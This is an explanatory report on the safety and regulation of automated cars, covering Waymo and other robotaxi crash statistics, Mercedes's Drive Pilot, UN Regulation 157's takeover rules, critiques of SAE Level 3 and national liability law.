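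The mix of cities makes little difference to the total here, unlike the mix of roads in the invented example. Waymo had 64 crashes, a third of the roughly 192 that its mileage would have produced at the human rate for each city. The mix of streets within each city is harder to check because nobody has published Waymo's mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. An overall average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes*, by Somvanshi, Tusti and colleagues (2025), cites a different study in which cars with automated driving systems were generally less likely to crash than human-driven ones but had 5.25 times the odds of crashing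 at dawn or dusk.

The injury figure needs more caution than the total because no one was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Of the 33 crashes of occupied Waymos, 15 involved an injury or had an unknown outcome. If all 64 cars had been occupied, the same share would give a rate of about 0.58 such crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.7 for human drivers counted the same way. The Waymo rate would still be about two-thirds lower, rather than the 81% lower that the table implies.

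Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is only weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate than that of human drivers. Human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one in 50 million miles. The Los Angeles Times has since described three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

Waymo's own later figures are even more favourable. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reported a 96% lower rate of injury crashes at intersections. The IIHS study is a useful check because Waymo did not choose which crashes to count, although it supplied the mileage and most of the crash descriptions. The study's result also fits earlier research that used other methods.

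These results apply to Waymo, not to Level 4 as a whole. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, and the researchers judged its cars the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise published no comparable mileage, so its crash rate is unknown. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless robotaxi miles between January and mid-October 2026. Human drivers in Austin would normally have about four injury crashes over that distance, so the result is encouraging. But Tesla kept these cars on slow streets, and its figure left out miles with a safety monitor on board.

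### The missing Level 3 figures

No one has published a crash rate for Level 3. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes Level 3 vehicles as very rare. NHTSA's order groups them with Levels 4 and 5. Somvanshi and colleagues sorted 4,649 Texas crashes from 2024 by level of automation, but they too combined Levels 3 to 5 and had no mileage data. A claim that cars at "Level 3 and above" crash less often may therefore rest almost entirely on Level 4 taxis.

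A useful estimate of the Level 3 crash rate would require a great deal of driving. Suppose that manual drivers have 0.5 crashes per million motorway miles, as in the invented example, and that Level 3 cars have a true rate of 0.6. A study would need about 400 million Level 3 miles, roughly eight times the distance in the Waymo study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

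### Whether the middle levels are worse

If intermediate levels were the most dangerous, crash rates would rise from Level 1 to Levels 2 and 3 and fall again at Level 4. Only the change from Level 1 to Level 2 has been tested at all directly. On limited-access roads, Nissan Rogues with Level 2 systems had a lower estimated rate of hitting the vehicle ahead than Rogues with only adaptive cruise control (Level 1), but the confidence intervals overlap, and the headlights and owners may have differed.

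There is no fair comparison of crash rates between Level 2 and Level 4. The best Level 2 studies cover privately owned cars on motorways, whose drivers used the system some of the time. The Waymo study covers a professionally maintained fleet that was always under automatic control, on city streets and not freeways. Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but this does not mean that people supervising a Level 2 system would have crashed more often than either Waymo's cars or human drivers.

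Crash rates therefore neither support nor refute the claim that intermediate levels are associated with more accidents. The Level 2 studies would probably have missed even a doubling of risk while the system was on, and there are no data to test the claim for Level 3. The evidence does justify not counting Level 2 as a safety feature, because studies have not yet shown that continuous steering and speed control adds to the large, repeatedly measured benefit of automatic braking.

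Manufacturers could settle much of this with data that many of their cars already collect. They would need to publish the number of crashes and miles driven with the system on and with it off, for the same cars and drivers, broken down by road type.

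## Level 3 cars in law and on the road

Nobody has published a crash rate for Level 3, partly because few people have driven such a car. The best-known Level 3 system is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which let the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class in 2026, the same year governments agreed on much broader international rules for automated driving.

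### What Drive Pilot did

Mercedes received approval for Drive Pilot in Germany in December 2021. According to ANSA's *Mercedes* (2021), it was the first system to meet the Level 3 requirements of UN Regulation 157. Mercedes offered it on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. While it was driving, the driver could shop online or send emails where the law allowed.

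Autozine's *Mercedes-Benz gecertificeerd voor Level 3 autonoom rijden* describes how Mercedes's Level 3 system worked. Two buttons on the steering wheel showed when the conditions were right, and the driver pressed one to hand over control. The car then kept its lane, speed and distance, and could brake or swerve within the lane to avoid something unexpected. It had lidar, cameras, radar, microphones to detect emergency vehicles, a moisture sensor in the wheel housing, and a map accurate to centimetres. Backup steering, brakes and power supply let it keep driving after a fault until the driver took over.

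If the driver did not respond to a takeover request within ten seconds, perhaps because of a medical emergency, the car made an emergency stop with its hazard lights on. It then placed an emergency call and unlocked the doors for rescuers.

In 2023, Drive Pilot reached the United States, where it was the only certified Level 3 system that drivers could buy. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives the system's US limits as 40 mph (64 km/h), clear daylight, and parts of California and Nevada. Mercedes later raised the top speed to 95 km/h, but only in Germany, as Carscoops reported.

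In January 2026, electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported that Mercedes was pausing its Level 3 programme. The updated S-Class came out that month without Drive Pilot, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it too, which would end Level 3 in the current Mercedes range. The replacement is a Level 2 system that drives hands-free at up to 85 mph on some highways and also handles city streets, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reported in November that selected owners in California would get the system in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027.

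### How Regulation 157 returns control to the driver

UN Regulation 157 sets the technical requirements for approving automated lane keeping systems. The original version took effect on 22 January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The United Nations reports that 57 parties now apply the regulation. In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has been in force since January 2023.

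Under this text, a driver can switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates opposing lanes. The system must do all the driving, obey traffic rules and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When it can't continue, it issues a takeover request, and the table shows what happens if the driver does nothing.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
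|---|---|
| At once | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any film or game on the built-in screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the alert stronger and, if the car is moving, include a physical warning such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin to stop, with hazard lights on and normally braking no harder than 4 m/s² |
| Once stationary | Switch the system off, and keep it off until someone restarts the car |

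The driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond, but a hazard may arrive sooner. When a problem is predictable, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it. Driving for ten seconds at a steady 130 km/h and then braking at 4 m/s² would take about 524 metres, compared with about 201 metres from 60 km/h. When a problem is unexpected, such as a load falling off a truck, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem and avoid the collision itself if time is short. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

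The driver can end the request only by steering, by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by holding the wheel while the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Requiring more than a touch of the wheel partly addresses the problem of drivers who reach for it before they understand the scene.

The car also has to check that someone is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It counts a seated driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement, or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could therefore travel for about 55 seconds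 before the car began to stop, or longer if the manufacturer allowed more than the minimum ten seconds after the request.

That would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, but here the system is supposed to drive safely in the meantime. The check is meant to confirm that the person is awake and able to drive, even if they are reading emails, so it serves a different purpose from the monitoring that the NTSB wanted for Autopilot.

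Other requirements address confusion about who is driving. The driver must be in control of the steering when switching the system off, and the car must not then switch automatically to another feature that steers or controls the speed. This should help prevent crashes like those in which drivers had switched off Autopilot's steering without noticing. A recorder must also store the interactions between the system and the driver so that investigators can establish who had control.

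Under the higher speed limit, a system that operates above 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes while bringing the car to a stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A car that stops in its lane is more likely to be hit on a free-flowing motorway than in a traffic jam. However, the car only has to choose the safest stopping place available, which may still be its own lane.

### Whether a car that stops itself is still Level 3

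SAE's Level 3 relies on a person to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction, but a car approved under Regulation 157 can stop even if nobody takes over. This sounds like Level 4, where the system performs the fallback.

When a car stops because the driver ignores a request to take over, SAE International calls the stop a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system. This distinction is awkward to apply to Regulation 157, under which the system that was driving also performs the stop and stays on until the car is stationary. SAE International also accepts a stop in the current lane as a minimal risk condition at Level 4, so the same manoeuvre can count as a fallback in one car and as an extra precaution in another.

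The Regulation 157 car is still best classed as Level 3, because its design depends on the driver. It will not operate without an available person in the driver's seat. After a severe failure, it may no longer meet the normal requirements, and then it only has to aim for a safe handover to the driver. Level 4 cars can also have rare, catastrophic failures that leave them able only to stop where they are, so the difference is partly one of degree. In practice, the level depends on what the manufacturer promises. If Mercedes had guaranteed that drivers could sleep in a traffic jam, a very similar car could have been Level 4.

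### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, the co-author of the 1978 scale, argued in 2019 that the 2016 edition of SAE's J3016 had left out a level. As they read it, a Level 3 car signals the driver to resume driving and switches off its automation after a suitable time, whether or not the driver has responded. They doubted that a driver who had been doing something else would always notice the request, understand the situation and know what to do.

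Even professional pilots can fail at this. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot's corrections were sometimes too strong. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Most drivers have far less training and may have less time. In slides published by the University of Tsukuba, Inagaki calculated that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in ten seconds.

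Inagaki and Sheridan used the older ten-level scale to design different takeover requests and compared their expected values. In the table, *p* is the probability that the driver takes over and *v* is the probability that the driver refuses. The benefit is *a* if the driver takes over and *b* if the car stops itself safely, and the loss is *c* if nobody is in control.

| Design of the request | If the driver does not respond | Expected value |
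|---|---|---|
| Car switches off after a set time | Nobody is driving | *ap* − *c*(1 − *p*) |
| The same, but the driver can refuse and make the car stop itself | Nobody is driving | *ap* + *bv* − *c*(1 − *p* − *v*) |
| Car keeps control until the driver has taken over | Car tries to stop safely | *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) |

Suppose drivers resume control after 980 of 1,000 requests, refuse five and ignore 15. The first design doesn't let drivers refuse, so those five requests also go unanswered and 20 cars are left with nobody driving. The second design leaves 15 such cars, and the third leaves none. The third design scores higher than the first by (*b* + *c*)(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond and a car that stops itself is better than one that nobody controls. A fourth design, in which the car switches off almost immediately, ranked last.

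Inagaki and Sheridan called this a mathematical proof that Level 3 as defined was not a sensible target. The algebra is sound but assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three designs. People who know their car will stop by itself may be slower to put down a phone. If the response rate fell from 98% to 90%, the third design would still be best unless a driver's takeover were much better than an automatic stop, as it could be where the car can only stop in a fast lane.

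They proposed two ways to repair the scale. SAE could restore the category called High Automation in its 2014 edition and put it between Levels 3 and 4. A car in that category alerts the driver several seconds ahead and reaches a minimal risk condition if the driver does not respond. Alternatively, SAE could rewrite Level 3 so that the automation performs the fallback when the driver does not respond. They also suggested transferring control gradually through forces on the steering wheel, so that driver and car share the steering during the handover.

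Another idea was for the car to slow down when it issues the request, which gives the driver more time and may reduce panic. But they found that, with the third design, slowing down helps only if the driver is more dependable than the automation in an emergency. Otherwise it encourages a less capable driver to take over from the automation.

SAE International did not make the proposed change, and Level 3 still relies on a person in the September 2026 edition. However, Regulation 157 requires the car to stop itself if nobody responds, so the cars it covers already follow the better design. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the SAE definition than to Drive Pilot.

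The evident malfunctions are harder to deal with, because a better takeover request cannot help if the car has not detected the fault. SAE International gives a broken suspension part as an example, and a person absorbed in an email could easily mistake the first signs of it for a rough road. Regulation 157 relies less on the person to notice faults. SAE International also lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a fault the person should notice, but the regulation classes it as a severe vehicle failure, after which the car can begin to stop at once.

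### The case for Level 3 and why companies left it

The best argument for Level 3 is that drivers no longer have to watch a machine that rarely needs help, which people do badly. Instead, the manufacturer has to build a car that can handle the driving until the person is ready to take over. The track experiments support this argument, since the only drivers who crashed were those who were supposed to supervise the car.

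Narrow conditions also reduce the risk. In a jam at 60 km/h there are no pedestrians or oncoming cars, the car can stop in about 35 metres even with moderate braking, and ten seconds is more than most drivers in experiments needed to take over. This argument gets weaker as speed rises. The rules stop films on the built-in screens but do not stop drivers from holding a phone, even though this slows takeovers.

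The same conditions made Drive Pilot hard to sell. Perez reported in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company had moved into Level 3 before it was much use to everyday drivers. A driver who paid for the system could use it only in slow traffic on certain roads, while a cheaper Level 2 system could help for most of the journey. TechSpot also mentioned rising costs and changes among suppliers.

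Responsibility gives carmakers another reason to prefer Level 2. In InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*, Burzer says that the driver is responsible at Level 2, and at Level 3 it is "the machine, the car, the software stack". A company that sells Level 3 accepts more of the blame for a crash and also has to pay for backup systems. But Level 2 doesn't fully protect carmakers from blame, since the Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash on Autopilot.

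Waymo gave up on handovers much earlier, when it was still Google's self-driving project. Its employees tested a motorway feature in 2013, and cameras recorded some of them using phones and napping. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that never need the passenger to drive.

Reports differ on whether Mercedes will do the same. *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* (Perez and Hindustan Times) reports that the company plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. But WardsAuto reported that Mercedes was assigning engineers to a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the UN limit, and Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* also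 reported that Level 3 development was continuing. A system that worked at normal motorway speeds would answer the complaint about usefulness, but it would be harder for the driver to take over.

### Who is responsible while the car drives

Regulation 157 determines which cars manufacturers can sell. National laws set out what the person in the driver's seat may do and who is responsible for a crash or a traffic offence.

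| Country | The person's duty while the system drives | Who answers for the driving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Stay ready to notice a request or an obvious problem, and take over without delay | The vehicle's keeper, whether or not at fault; the driver if at fault | In force since 2017 |
| Britain | Respond to a takeover request | The company authorised for the self-driving feature | Act passed in 2024; the government planned full implementation for late 2027 |
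| China | Take over when the system asks | The organisation operating the car in the pilot, which can seek repayment from others such as the manufacturer | First permits granted in December 2025 |

Germany's Road Traffic Act still treats the person as the driver, even when they have legally stopped watching the road. The driver's duty to respond to obvious problems is much like SAE's provision for evident malfunctions, and has the same weakness. Burzer's statement that the machine is responsible also simplifies German law. An injured person would normally claim from the keeper's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective.

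Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two criteria instead of SAE levels. The first is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The second is whether the self-driving feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to take control. That person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. This protection ends once the car issues a takeover request and the time allowed for responding runs out. The user-in-charge still has ordinary duties such as insuring the car. The Act divides responsibility more clearly than German law does, because the user-in-charge does not have to judge when a fault has become obvious.

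The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the government to list cars that can drive themselves and insurers to pay victims first. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described that listing in May 2026.

China has introduced Level 3 through a small pilot with named cars and roads. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved a Changan model for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox model for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Designated companies operate these cars. The ministry is also moving to tighten supervision at Level 2. Rules it proposed in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027, would require cars to check both the driver's hands and eyes.

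### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, not only for lane keeping on motorways. The rules do not cover assisted driving. A separate UN regulation on driver control assistance covers those systems and treats them as SAE Level 2.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, must show that their tests are credible, and must monitor and report how their cars perform after sale. The rules rely more on this evidence than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits systems that must handle countless situations, but the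 outcome depends heavily on how well the authorities examine each manufacturer's case.

Governments adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. According to CTV News, the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists these three countries, the European Union, Britain and Japan among the leaders of the work on the 1998 version.

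The version under the 1958 Agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) formally received the draft on 28 July and gave countries six months to object. That fits the January 2027 date a UN official gave in the CTV News report. Until then, Regulation 157 remains the UN's standard for approving Level 3 cars on motorways.

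According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 also covers features that can hand control to a "fallback user", so it keeps the arrangement that Inagaki and Sheridan criticised. The details of the handover are still under discussion. In October 2026 GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. It would require the car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, instead of starting to switch off, when too little time is left for a handover.
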